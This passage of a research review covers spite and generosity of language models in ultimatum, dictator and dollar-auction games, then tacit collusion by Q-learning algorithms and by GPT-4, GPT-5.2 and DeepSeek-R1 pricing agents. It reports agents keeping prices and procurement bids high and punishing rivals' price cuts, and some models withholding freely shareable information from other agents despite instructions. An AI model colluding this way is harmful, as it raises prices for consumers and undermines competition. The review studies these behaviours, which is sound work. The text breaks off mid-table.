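In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. People typically offer slightly more than 40% of the sum.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models as both proposer and responder, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model for an offer and, separately, for the lowest share it would accept. The last column of the table gives the spite weight α that would produce that minimum. A spiteful responder gets s − α(1 − s) from accepting a share s and zero from rejecting it, so it should reject any share below α/(1 + α).

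| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Spite weight that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 0.57 |

A low minimum acceptable offer is good evidence against spite. If GPT-5 mini had a spite weight of even 0.2, it would reject offers below 17%, because rejection would cost the proposer much more than it would cost the model.

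A high minimum is much harder to interpret. People often reject offers below about 30% (Teo 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*). A spite weight of 0.43 would explain that, but so would envy. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human envy weights of 0.6 to 1.0, which imply minimum shares of 27% to 33%. A responder might also want to punish unfairness or think that one ought to refuse a bad deal. Mistral and the small Llama model have high minimums, but they also offer more than half, which a spiteful proposer would do only if it expected the other side to reject a smaller offer.

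GPT-5 mini's answers in the two studies conflict. Preferring B to A in the first version of the point game requires a spite weight of at least 0.2 or an envy weight of at least 0.5, but the minimum offer it would accept in the ultimatum game implies that both weights are close to zero. The ultimatum instructions don't mention evaluation or ranking, so its concern for relative standing in the point game more likely came from that game's wording than from a stable preference.

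### Are the generous models really generous?

The models' explanations suggest that many large offers are meant to avoid rejection. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and offer an AI $9 to make acceptance more likely. This resembles the caution that led some models to underbid in second-price auctions.

A model's generosity also depends on whose money is at stake. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offers another AI about 92% of $10 when it plays for itself, but only about 20% when it advises a person. A model's generosity in its own games may therefore predict little about how it would bid for a client.

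A low offer isn't necessarily profitable either. GPT-5 mini advised people to offer others only a few percent. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that this advice loses more than 90% of the available payoff if the other person rejects anything below 25%.

In the dictator game, the other player has to accept whatever the first player gives, so the first player has no reason to fear rejection. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did in this game. All the models except DeepSeek also accepted lower offers than people did in the ultimatum game, and both results are evidence against spite.

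Larger and newer models vary a lot. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Claude models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of ten-round games, when the other player could no longer reward or punish it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperative partner in that round gives up two points and the partner gains three, which is the opposite of spite. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 1.5% of rounds overall, but this could be self-interest rather than spite, because a player earns more in each round by refusing to cooperate.

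### A cleaner test of spite

A better test would let a model give up some of its own earnings to harm someone who has done nothing to it. Punishing someone who behaved badly isn't enough to show spite, even when the punisher gives something up to do it. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes a task in which an observer with 10 points watches one person divide 30 points with another, and can give up as many as 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models' willingness to give up points looks like a concern for fairness. A purely spiteful observer would also punish people who divided the points equally.

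Economists measure spite with "money-burning" games. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people could spend their own tokens to cut another person's bonus, by five tokens for each one spent, with no benefit to themselves. This is the same price as moving from A to B in the first version of the point game. But the researchers chose targets who had got their answers from a language model, because they wanted to study resentment of undeserved money. A test of spite in a language model would need a blameless target and instructions that don't hint at a contest.

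Psychologists also have a standard test, the Social Value Orientation slider. A person makes six choices, each from nine ways to divide points with a stranger, which gives a fuller picture than one menu with a single generous option. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) explains the scoring, which converts the average amounts into an angle. A person who scores below −12° is classed as competitive. Someone who averages 85 points for themselves and 40 for the other person scores about −16°.

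### The dollar auction

In a dollar auction, two bidders take turns raising their bids for a dollar. Both pay their final bids, but only the higher bidder gets the dollar. The economist Martin Shubik introduced the game in 1971 to show how conflicts escalate. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and the other $1. The first can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other then quits. The other player soon faces the same choice, so the bids can climb far past a dollar. In experiments, people often pay considerably more than a dollar.

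In a dollar auction, the higher bidder wins a dollar, but both bidders pay what they bid. Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that the right opening bid ends this auction at once if both players maximise profit and know how much the other can spend. Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents and each player has $2.50. Neither player will raise its own bid by more than 95 cents, because a larger raise would cost at least as much as the prize. A player who has already bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 and win for certain, and a player who has bid $0.60 can jump to $1.55. So if the first player opens at $0.60, the second can't profitably reach a safe position and should quit.

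Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, worked out how spite changes this solution. A spiteful player will make larger raises, because winning also keeps the dollar from the rival. With a spite weight of 0.5, the largest worthwhile raise is $1.45, so the opening bid that would end the auction is $1.05. That is more than the prize, and any lower bid would start a bidding war. The table shows predictions from their formulas for these budgets when the players know each other's spite weights (converted here to the α scale).

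| Spite weights | Outcome | What the two players pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The first player opens at $0.60 and the other quits | $0.60 and nothing |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Neither player bids | Nothing |
| 1 and 0.5 | The more spiteful player wins with the smallest bid | $0.05 and nothing |
| 1 and 1 | Bids rise until one player spends its whole budget | $2.50 and $1.50 |

Mild spite on both sides can therefore prevent a fight. Two strongly spiteful players always fight, and in the last row each ends up $1.50 poorer. A strongly spiteful player does very well against a milder one, who sees that a fight would be long and stays out. But with small budgets of $1.50 each, the milder player in the third row would fight too, because the damage to its rival would outweigh its own loss.

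Escalation can also happen without spite. Waniek and colleagues cite earlier work showing that players can escalate when they choose partly at random or don't know how strong their opponent is. According to *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010), when there are no budget limits, it is an equilibrium for one player always to continue and the other always to stop, so two players who each expect the other to stop could both keep bidding.

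The evidence from language models is thin. In *Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*, a 2023 hackathon project, Broadley and Huang ran 50 auctions between copies of GPT-3.5. Twenty never finished, mostly because the models kept talking without bidding. In the other 30, bids rarely passed a dollar. But Broadley and Huang had told the models to win by any strategy, including collusion, and let them negotiate between bids, and some tried to split the winnings. In a few earlier trials without a second model, GPT-3.5 bid up to about a dollar and then quit, losing everything it had bid. The project provides almost no evidence of what current models would do.

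Teo's May 2026 review found no published comparison of language models and people in all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, or in Tullock contests, where everyone pays and a higher bid only improves the odds of winning. Teo's follow-up, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), studied a guessing game and a public-goods game instead. Affonso's 38 games include an all-pay auction, but the published results combine it with other competitive games.

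### When only the instructions change

Instructions can easily make a model more generous or more selfish. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only whether the prompt for a dictator game described the player as generous or selfish. The "generous" model gave away 49.1% of the money on average, while the "selfish" one still gave away 22.1%. People give about 28%. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found similar shifts in trust games with older models, though their size varied by model.

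How far ahead a bidder looks can also matter. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) used Gemini models in a game where each player pays its bid and receives a share of a prize in proportion to that bid. When instructed to maximize profit in the current round, the models settled on bids near the equilibrium. They cooperated more when the prompt covered several rounds.

This game would suit a direct test of whether players pursue relative profit. With two players and a prize worth V, players who maximise their own profit should each bid V/4 and earn V/4, while players who maximise the difference between their profits should each bid V/2 and earn nothing. An experimenter could change only the sentence of the instructions that states the goal and see whether bids doubled.

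Existing auction experiments only partly test whether language models give up profit to get ahead of rivals. Fish and colleagues found that changing the prompt's wording cut bidders' average profit in a repeated first-price auction from 11.5% of value to 0.6%. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes an auction in which models with different objectives settled into different niches, especially when they had more money. Neither experiment compares instructions to maximise profit, to win and to beat the rival while keeping everything else the same. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

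If models have a preference of their own, it should show up even when their instructions oppose it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers a possible example. Some models often failed to share information with other agents, even though they were told to maximise the whole group's revenue and sharing cost nothing. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 were evidently able to help, because a payment of $1,000 for each truthful message, a tenth of the value of a task, more than doubled o3's performance and improved that of the other two by 50% to 80%.

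One explanation is that the models had picked up a habit of trying to beat other agents. The researchers tried hiding the other agents' results, which should help if rivalry is the cause. Hiding them can help models that cooperate unreliably, but it can also remove information that better cooperators use to coordinate. A model might also fail to share because nothing in the task prompted it to, and a payment would fix that too.

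## Do learning algorithms collude in auctions, pricing and trading?

In simulations, simple learning algorithms often charge high prices when they sell and bid low when they buy, even though they can't communicate and nobody has told them to cooperate. In some experiments, they have learned to punish a rival that competes harder. In others, they have only failed to learn that competing would be profitable, and a different algorithm in the same auction bids competitively. Most of this evidence comes from Q-learning.

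### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps its running estimates of immediate and later profit in a table, with one estimate for each action in each situation it can meet. After every round, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate λ sets how far one round can move the estimate. Economists usually call it α, but here α is the spite weight. As before, δ is what a euro in the next round is worth today.

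Suppose a seller charges 1.78, and its estimate for that price is 6.00. It earns 0.32, and the best estimate in its new situation is 6.40. If λ is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40), or 6.06. Learning takes many rounds because the old estimate gets 85% of the weight in each update.

A Q-learner usually picks the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random, because otherwise it would never discover better options. Most experimenters reduce the share of random choices over time.

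A single Q-learner in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy if it keeps trying every action. This guarantee doesn't hold when two Q-learners share a market, because each one changes the other's environment as it learns.

### Sellers that punish price cuts

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used the two-seller market described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each Q-learner could choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. It therefore had 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations.

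The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. A session normally ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They then measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). Average profits ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings they tried, and were 85% in the one they studied most closely.

To find out what kept prices high, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had settled on the same price, the most common one was 1.78. If one seller dropped below that, the other cut its own price by about 13% in the next round, to roughly 1.54. The seller that cut first also charged about 1.54 in that round instead of going straight back to 1.78. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds.

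This response made undercutting unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases. Under the market's demand formula, a seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.58 raises its profit from 0.32 to 0.35 for one round, but earns only about 0.25 in the next.

When the forced price cut was small, both sellers went below that reduced price in the next round. This looks much more like punishment than like prices drifting back to the level where they had settled.

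Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Q-learners with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, so that future losses mattered little, the profit gain fell to 16%, most of which could be due to the limited choice of prices.

Collusion persisted under most other changes to the market. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and it was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. Collusion weakened most when another firm entered and left at random, with the gain falling below 60% and price cuts often being profitable.

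### Bidders that drift down to low bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that Q-learners can keep bids low even when they have no memory and so cannot learn to punish each other. Two bidders who each value an item at exactly 1 compete in a million auctions. Bids range from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and ties are broken at random. Each bidder keeps only one estimate for each of the 19 possible bids and learns only its own result.

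In second-price auctions, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, the seller's revenue averaged 0.24. Equilibrium bidding would have brought in 0.95 or, as a later version of the paper adds, 0.90.

In the first-price auction, low bids keep coming back through a cycle:

1. Both bidders bid 0.30. Each wins half the auctions and earns an average of 0.35.
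2. One of them happens to try 0.35. It now wins every time and earns 0.65, so it switches to the higher bid.
3. The other earns nothing at 0.30, so its estimate for that bid falls. It tries other bids and may also settle on 0.35.
4. They now share the wins again but earn an average of only 0.325. Their estimates for 0.35 fall. The bidder that switched first still has a high estimate for 0.30, because it last used that bid when it was profitable.
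5. Before long, both try 0.30 again. If they do so at about the same time, it pays, and the cycle starts over.

Outbidding the rival by a single step keeps the bids close together. Suppose one bidder is at 0.30 and the other has risen to 0.80. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder earns 0.20 but would earn 0.65 by bidding 0.35. It therefore tends to lower its bid, and the next time the two bids are equal, they are low.

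In a second-price auction, the higher bidder gains nothing by lowering its bid. If its rival bids 0.30, it pays 0.30 and earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. When the rival raises its bid to match, the two are therefore likely to end up at a high bid. Once both bid 0.95, a bidder that goes lower loses the auction, and its rival has no reason to lower its own bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against several others. One was that bidding stays competitive in the second-price auction because it has a dominant strategy, which might be easier to learn. To test this, they tried auctions without a dominant strategy, in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. Bidding still stayed competitive when the price was close to the second-highest bid, and low bids became more common as the winner's own bid was given more weight.

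In the first-price auction, restricting random experiments to neighbouring bids should have helped bidders find profitable higher bids more often, but it changed little. This suggests that rarely finding such bids does not explain the low bidding either. Second-price bidders climbed back to 0.95 even when they started at 0.40, so they had not simply missed the chance to collude. Adding an artificial pull towards low bids did make them end up lower, as the explanation predicts.

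The same approach explains why bids don't fall all the way to 0.05. Early on, when the rival is bidding at random, a bid of 0.05 hardly ever wins, so the bidder's estimate of its value falls sharply. When bidders could also submit negative bids, which amounted to sitting out, they settled on 0.05 more often.

Adding a third bidder made low bids less common, but they returned when the bidders gave more weight to future profit. The later version reports that the difference between the two formats also holds when the bidders' values are unequal.

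Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. It fails the strict test that Ivaldi and colleagues use, because there is no threat, but it meets the looser one that Fish and colleagues apply to software. A bidder also has more to gain by changing its bid than the sellers in the pricing experiment had by changing their prices. Against a rival that stays at 0.30, a bidder could nearly double its profit by bidding 0.35, whereas the trained sellers were typically within about 0.2% of the most they could have earned against each other.

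### Telling losers the winning bid

When Google moved its display-advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A Q-learner can use that number to calculate what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned, and update all 19 estimates after each auction.

This breaks the cycle at its fourth step. When both bidders bid 0.35, each learns that 0.30 would have earned nothing and corrects its old overestimate of that bid's payoff. Each also learns that 0.40 would have earned 0.60 for certain. Bids therefore rise one increment at a time. In 500 simulations, they ended close to the equilibrium, mostly at 0.90.

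The extra information might have the opposite effect on algorithms with memory. They could use it to check whether a rival is keeping its bids low, or to take turns winning. Banchio and Skrzypacz raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Do the results hold in other auctions?

The gap between 0.95 and 0.24 looks unusually large. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, Rawat (2023) ran three experiments of 500 trials each, with up to 100,000 auctions per trial. Each trial used a random combination of auction format, number of bidders, reserve price and algorithm settings.

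In the first experiment, every bidder valued the item at 1, as before. First-price auctions earned 0.09 less than second-price ones, slightly less than one step between the allowed bids. The gap was 0.12 when values changed from round to round, and 0.21 when Rawat replaced the Q-learners with bandit algorithms, which estimate the immediate profit from each bid and ignore later rounds.

The gap between formats depended heavily on the settings. In the first experiment, it was 0.14 for Q-learners that experimented completely at random and 0.03 for those that favoured promising bids. (Rawat's abstract reports this comparison backwards.) The gap was 0.12 when Q-learners updated one estimate at a time and 0.07 when they updated all of them. Adding bidders narrowed the gap for Q-learners but widened it for bandits.

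Some of the gap between formats may come from learners that overbid in second-price auctions, where the penalty for a slight overbid is small, so the gap doesn't prove that first-price bids were too low. In the second experiment, revenue averaged 0.64 across both formats. Equilibrium bidding would have raised less than 0.6 with this mix of two, four and six bidders if their information was spread evenly between 0 and 1.

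Search engines sell several advertising positions at once. In the usual format, the highest bidder gets the best position, the next gets the second-best, and each pays the next-highest bid per click. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) simulated six such auctions with bidders who value a click differently.

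The table shows the search engine's revenue as a percentage of a standard benchmark. The benchmark is revenue in the lowest-revenue equilibrium where no advertiser would rather have the position above at the price now paid for it. The "informed" Q-learners started with better estimates. The neural networks had access to the auction's rules and could calculate what each bid would have earned.

| Auction | Q-learners | Informed Q-learners | Neural networks |
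|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 1 position | 65% | 67% | 104% |
| 3 bidders, 2 positions | 92% | 90% | 105% |
| 5 bidders, 4 positions | 102% | 93% | 95% |
| 4 bidders, 3 positions | 103% | 95% | 88% |
| 3 bidders, 3 positions, very unequal clicks | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| 3 bidders, 3 positions, similar values | 122% | 92% | 87% |

Informed Q-learners fell short of the benchmark in all six auctions, compared with only three for ordinary Q-learners. Better-informed bidders can therefore reduce the seller's revenue, even though telling losers the winning bid raised revenue in the single-item auction. Revenue also fell when one agency bid for several advertisers.

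The first row of the table is an ordinary second-price auction between bidders who value a click at 2 and 1. The weaker bidder should bid 1, but it bid 0.65 on average, so the winner paid about a third less than it should have. The weaker bidder loses and earns nothing with either bid, so it gets no sign that 0.65 is a mistake. This problem didn't arise when both bidders valued the item at 1, because the loser could always gain by bidding more.

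In procurement the lowest bid wins, so collusion pushes bids up. In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026), two Q-learners competed for a contract that cost them nothing to fulfil. They could bid from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6, and each chose its bid based on the previous round's bids. After 100,000 rounds their bids averaged about 0.6, compared with a competitive bid of 1/6.

Such large steps make the comparison uncertain. If both firms bid 2/6, each earns an average of 1/6, and neither can do better by undercutting. So 2/6 is also an equilibrium, and measured from there the increase is less than twofold instead of nearly fourfold. Still, 0.6 is well above both equilibrium bids. In the one run that Tai describes in detail, a firm that had bid 2/3 responded to a rival's bid of 1/2 by dropping to 1/6, which resembles the punishment in the pricing experiment. With three firms, the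 average bid fell to about 2/6.

Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, tested several more advanced learning algorithms in a model of procurement. Their results are more reassuring: the lowest-price rule generally, but not always, resists tacit coordination. Each firm in the model chooses between a fair price and a higher collusive one, which is profitable only if every firm picks it. With only two prices, firms can't undercut each other slightly or punish each other mildly, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

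### Trading on private information

In the standard model of informed trading, a few speculators know something about an asset's value. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders. A speculator who buys heavily pushes the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for the other speculators. As a group, they earn more if they all trade less.

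*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaced the speculators with Q-learners and found that the Q-learners limited their trading enough to earn supracompetitive profits. They did so in one of two ways, depending on the market.

In some markets, the Q-learners punish rivals that seem to have stopped trading cautiously. If the price moves further than cautious trading would explain, they trade aggressively for a while, which hurts everyone, and then become cautious again. This works only when other investors add little noise to the price, because in a noisy market a large price movement is weak evidence that a rival has stopped trading cautiously.

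In noisier markets, the profits come from a mistake that all the speculators make. An aggressive order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The Q-learner then lowers its estimate of that order's value and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low even though aggressive orders are profitable on average. Cautious orders produce smaller losses, so the Q-learner keeps using them. Because all the speculators learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, which sustains their profits without any need for punishment.

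In both cases, prices reflect less of what the speculators know. The time collusion takes is a practical obstacle for sellers of ordinary goods, but not for traders. Calvano and colleagues point out that algorithms in financial markets can interact millions of times within days or even hours.

### How long does it take?

In a typical setting, the pricing Q-learners took about 850,000 rounds to settle. If they changed prices every five minutes, that would take eight years, and they would start by charging random prices.

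Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their software in simulations before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired each trained seller with a new partner. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the sellers had learned applied only to their old partner. But the sellers adapted in less than a tenth of the original training time and recovered much of the loss.

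Time is less of a problem in advertising. A bidder that enters 10,000 similar auctions a day would reach a million in just over three months, but the auctions and the competitors would have to stay similar throughout.

### How much depends on the algorithm?

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) poses the most serious challenge to the auction results. It reproduces the low first-price bids and then changes the algorithms. In the original experiment, every estimate of what a bid would earn started at 100, more than a bidder could earn, which encouraged the algorithms to try every bid. When the estimates started at zero and the rate of random bids stayed constant, the Q-learners bid 0.95.

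They also matched the original Q-learner with other common algorithms, all of them bandits. Exp3 and Thompson sampling pick bids at random, favoring those that have done well. Epsilon-greedy picks the best bid so far but occasionally tries a random one. UCB1 adds a bonus to bids it has rarely tried.

| First-price auction, both values 1 | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Original Q-learner against itself | 0.25 |
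| Original Q-learner against UCB1 | 0.28 |
| Original Q-learner against epsilon-greedy | 0.64 |
| Original Q-learner against Thompson sampling | 0.83 |
| Original Q-learner against Exp3 | 0.85 |
| Q-learner with estimates starting at zero, against itself | 0.95 |

Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is "an exception and not the rule". The UCB1 result is a reason for some caution about that conclusion, particularly since Rawat's bandits, which showed the largest gap between formats, belong to the same family of algorithms.

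Firms may have little reason to use a competitive algorithm even when one is available. Both bidders value the item at 1, so they keep whatever the seller doesn't receive. Two of the original Q-learners together keep 0.75 per auction, or about 0.375 each. If one firm switches to Exp3, the two together keep only 0.15, less than either earned before. A firm that tried both algorithms and kept the more profitable one would therefore stay with the Q-learner.

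In theory, many learners should end up competing. In this auction, a bid of 0.05 never earns more than a bid of 0.10, whatever the rival does, so a good learner should drop it. Once neither bidder uses 0.05, a bid of 0.10 never earns more than a bid of 0.15, and repeating the argument rules out every bid below 0.90. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that a broad class of algorithms converges to equilibrium when at least two bidders share the highest value. These algorithms, which include Exp3, rarely choose actions with a poor average record. Nisan and Zerah state a similar conclusion in the title of their 2026 paper, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*.

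This argument doesn't apply to the original Q-learners because they compare an up-to-date estimate for one bid with an outdated estimate for another. It also doesn't apply to the pricing experiment, where sellers that remember past prices can make undercutting unprofitable in the long run, even though it raises profit in the current round.

### Low revenue without collusion

First-price auctions can also earn less because advertisers often judge the agency that bids for them by its return on investment. This ratio of profit to spending tends to be higher when the agency buys at low prices.

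For two bidders with values between 0 and 1 and a reserve price of 0.05, Bichler and colleagues calculate that the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction is v/(1 + ln(v/0.05)), where v is the bidder's value. Our bidder, whose value is 0.4, should therefore bid 0.13, compared with 0.20 if it were maximizing profit. In a second-price auction, it should bid 0.4 under either objective.

When both bidders aim for return on investment, the seller earns 0.20 from a first-price auction and 0.34 from a second-price one. If only one does, first-price revenue is still only 0.24. The difference shrinks as more bidders join. In simulations with three bidders and ten million auctions, Exp3 learners with this goal also reached the equilibrium.

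Real advertising exchanges have reported revenue losses after switching to first-price auctions, and bids fell in at least one case that researchers examined. Collusion would explain these declines, but so would agencies that care about return on investment. Outsiders can't see what an advertisement is worth to each bidder, so they can't tell how far bids are below equilibrium. The exchanges also switched at different times, while advertising budgets were changing for other reasons.

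The evidence on prices is somewhat stronger. Rawat summarises three field studies. Assad and colleagues found that German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 9% in competitive markets and by up to 28% where there were only two stations. Brown and MacKay studied five large online retailers of allergy medicines and estimated that software for changing prices quickly raised prices by 10%. Musolff found that pricing algorithms on Amazon lowered prices on average, but that sellers regularly raised prices at night to encourage others to follow.

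These studies show that pricing software can raise prices, but not that Q-learning or a similar algorithm was responsible, because firms rarely disclose which algorithms they use. A simple rule that always matches a rival's price within minutes could also discourage price cuts, with no learning involved.

### The opposite of spite

When these learners buy, they typically bid too little, whereas a spiteful bidder bids too much. The difference is clearest for a bidder about to lose a second-price auction. In the two-bidder search auction, the weaker bidder valued a click at 1 and its rival valued it at 2. If the weaker bidder were spiteful, with α = 1, and knew both values, it would rather win than lose at any price up to 1.5, so it could safely bid that much to make its rival pay more. The Q-learner bid 0.65, because its losing bid had no effect on its own profit.

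Goodwill is not a plausible explanation for the low bids either, because the Q-learners' reward gives no weight to the rival's profit. When both bidders bid 0.30 in the first-price auction, a bidder that moves to 0.35 raises its own profit by 0.30 and lowers its rival's by 0.35. A bidder that understood this and stayed at 0.30 would have to value its rival's profit at 86% of its own, a spite weight of about −0.86.

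This behaviour should change if each Q-learner were instead rewarded for how far its profit exceeds its rival's. The learners would then gain nothing by returning together to a lower bid, and bids should rise as they outbid each other one step at a time.

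## Do language models collude when they cannot talk to each other?

Two language models that set prices in the same market often end up charging well above the competitive price within a few hundred rounds, although they exchange nothing but prices. This counts as collusion under the loose definition that Fish and colleagues use. The evidence is much weaker under the strict definition, which requires a threat, because few of the models tested punish a rival for cutting its price.

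### A reminder that changes the price

Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in the two-seller market where Q-learners had colluded, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had a market to itself. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Besides its costs, past results and notes, each agent saw a statement that no customer would pay more than a certain amount, always at least 1.5 times the monopoly price. It did not know that its rival was a program. In two thirds of the runs the researchers multiplied all money amounts by 3.2 or 10, in case the model had favourite numbers. (The figures here undo this.)

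The experiment used two prompts, each run 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority and included instructions to explore many pricing strategies. The "profit prompt" repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

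With the undercutting prompt, prices over the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profit came close to the monopoly level. Even without the reminder about undercutting, agents with the profit prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

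Prices stayed high despite random swings in demand and a quality advantage for one seller. When the two sellers had different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Fish and colleagues also rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory this should weaken collusion, but the average price barely moved, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

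In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profit prompt and setting the model to reason at length. The table gives profits per seller in a market of 100 potential customers.

| Agents | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, earlier profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 |
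| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.93 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 did with the undercutting prompt but earned slightly less. If both sellers had charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, so the average must include many rounds in which prices were unequal or too high.

### Planting a plan

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, and 239 of them mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. These sentences were more common with the profit prompt, which also led to higher prices. But a model might write about price wars without this affecting its prices.

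Fish and colleagues went back to a round between 2 and 13 in each finished run. They erased the agent's notes, replaced its plan with one sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 of these reruns, the price was on average 0.039 higher than the agent's original price. In another 4,032 reruns, the new plan was to undercut, and the price was 0.038 lower.

Erasing the notes could itself have changed the price, but it can't explain why the price rose in one set of reruns and fell in the other. The difference between the two sets, 0.077, is therefore the best measure of the planted sentence's effect, and is about a sixth of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices.

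The price-war sentence also had a larger effect on agents with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than on those with the profit prompt (0.020), as one would expect if agents with the profit prompt were already wary of cutting prices. So the plans influence the prices. It is less clear whether fear of price wars explains most of the price elevation, because the agents rarely wrote about price wars and the reruns cover only the first few rounds, before prices had settled.

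### Bidding to pay less or to win more

Fish and colleagues then ran first-price auctions between two GPT-4 agents that valued the item equally. After each auction, the agents learned whether they had won and the lowest bid that would have won. The researchers tested two prompts, both of which again made long-run profit the top priority and asked for exploration. One added that lower bids mean lower payments and thus higher profits after a win, and the other added that higher bids make winning more likely. They did 12 runs of 300 auctions with each prompt.

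| What the prompt stressed | Bids | Average profit per bidder | Seller's revenue this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower payments | Often well below value | 11.5% of value | 77% of value |
| Winning more often | About the full value | 0.6% of value | 99% of value |

In equilibrium, two bidders with the same value both bid all of it, to within about a cent, so the agents reminded about winning were not overbidding. The other agents bid below that even though they knew the lowest winning bid, the information that had made the Q-learners compete. They still held back far less than those Q-learners had when they left the seller with 24% of the value.

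This is the closest thing so far to a test of the win-rate forecast, and it supports the forecast only in part. Stressing wins was associated with higher bids, as the theory predicts. But an agent that cared only about winning would have bid above the item's value and lost money, whereas these agents stopped at about the point where profit reached zero, which makes sense because profit was still their stated priority.

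The auction also can't distinguish most of the other goals. When bidders have equal values, a profit maximiser, a spiteful bidder and a bidder that only wants to finish ahead should all bid the full value or just under it. Only a bidder that values winning for its own sake should bid more than the full value. The experiment had no neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether one reminder raised bids or the other lowered them. Fish and colleagues don't report repeating the auction with a newer model.

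### When the sellers differ

Firms that compete with each other are unlikely to use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same market to test what happens when the agents differ. The main agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The prompt stated how much the seller should value future profit. A "patient" seller valued a euro in the next round at 0.95 euros today, and a "short-sighted" one valued it at nothing. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

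| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
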